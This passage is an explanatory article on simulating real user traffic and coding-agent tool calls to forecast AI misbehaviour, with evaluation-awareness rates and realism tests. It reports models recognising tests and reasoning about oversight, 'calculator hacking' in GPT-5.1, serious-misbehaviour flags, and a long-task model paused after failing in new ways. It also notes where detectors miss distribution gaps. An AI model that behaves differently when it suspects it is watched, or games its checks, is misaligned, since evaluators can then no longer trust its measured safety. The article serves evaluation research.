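### Why equal detection rates do not prove a match

Williams and colleagues also asked whether a model could recognise the simulation as a test. GPT-5.2 wrote all the replies, and a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and classified it as real use or an evaluation. The table shows how often the classifying copy chose "evaluation".

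| Source | Conversations | Classified as evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | about 300,000 | 5.38% |
| Deployment simulation | about 224,000 | 5.12% |
| Traditional evaluations, by type | 360 to about 10,000 | 98.9–100% |

The gap between real traffic and the traditional evaluations implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.93 between their transcripts. The detector relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

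The two rates near 5% are only weak evidence of a match, because they put no upper limit on the distance. If the simulation had replaced every medical record in traffic with a tax question, the detector would probably have flagged about as many conversations as before, since neither looks like an exam, but the distance could have been 0.3. The detector also looked for signs of an evaluation, whereas a classifier trained to separate simulated from real conversations might find differences unrelated to testing.

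The rates differ by 0.26 percentage points. With samples this large, that is about four standard errors, so a test of equality would reject, but the difference is too small to matter in practice.

Other measurements on the same kind of data show larger relative gaps. A monitor searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying, for statements that the model was undergoing an alignment evaluation. It found them in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. Reasoning about oversight in general appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of simulated ones. The detection rates alone would not have shown either difference. All these rates are far below those in the traditional alignment evaluations, where reasoning about oversight appeared in 62–76% of samples.

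### Simulating tools for coding agents

Coding agents are harder to simulate because each step depends on the state of files, servers and other programs. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4.

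The tool simulator works better with more information. Williams and colleagues gave it four additional resources:

- the original session, so that a repeated command can return the same result, including any error that occurred at the time
- a copy of the code as it was then, in which the simulator can run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything.

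To check realism, they used what is in effect a classifier two-sample test. A model saw the start of a session and two continuations in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them. A model that could not tell the two apart would pick the simulated one 50% of the time.

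But the real continuations came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, which was more misaligned in most categories in OpenAI's tests. The two sets of continuations must therefore have had different distributions, and the judge did not detect the difference. Williams and colleagues had also tuned the simulator against this judge for eight rounds, while improving the judge as well. A score near 50% means that this judge could not tell the two sets apart.

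A stronger judge did find some difference. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, Sol itself was the judge. It picked the simulated continuation 42% of the time, so its accuracy was 58%. That accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.08 by the previous section's formula for the AUROC, ignoring sampling error.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar figure, 42.6%, for a simulation of 54,218 internal Codex tasks. Although the prompts were real, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original sessions came from several models, so part of the gap between 9.6% and 0.76% may be due to differences between models rather than the simulation.

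This affects how to read the main result, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Astra's advantage was about the same when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had expressed such awareness, but that check cannot account for awareness that a model does not write down. OpenAI also cautions that results from employees' coding sessions do not directly measure safety for outside users.

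### Rare failures, new uses and private logs

A random sample of traffic contains few of the conversations that lead to rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their search of 700,000 real conversations would find any new kind that occurred at least ten times. A kind with a true rate of 0.00286% would occur about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten such kinds, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. The search found no new kinds. On a service that sends 100 million replies a day, however, misbehaviour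 just below that rate would still occur almost 3,000 times daily. The main evidence that the search is reliable is one case, in which a retrospective search of simulated replies found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1.

To study rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations where failures are likely, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. A graph-based test would reject such a sample for not matching traffic, but with the right weights, the sample could be used to estimate a rare failure rate much more precisely than a matched sample of the same size.

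New uses are a harder problem because past conversations may not contain them. People ask a model for what they believe it can do, so a more capable model gets different requests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. Prompts from shorter tasks may give a model few opportunities for such failures, even if they closely match the traffic of the time.

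Outside evaluators face all these limits and also lack access to the logs. They can run WildChat prompts through a public model, but they usually can't see its chain of thought. In Williams and colleagues' WildChat test, hiding the chain of thought from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found a larger effect for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. It is also unclear whether WildChat works as well for other companies' models, because all its conversations were with OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't easily check this, because only the developer can measure the real rates needed to test a forecast.
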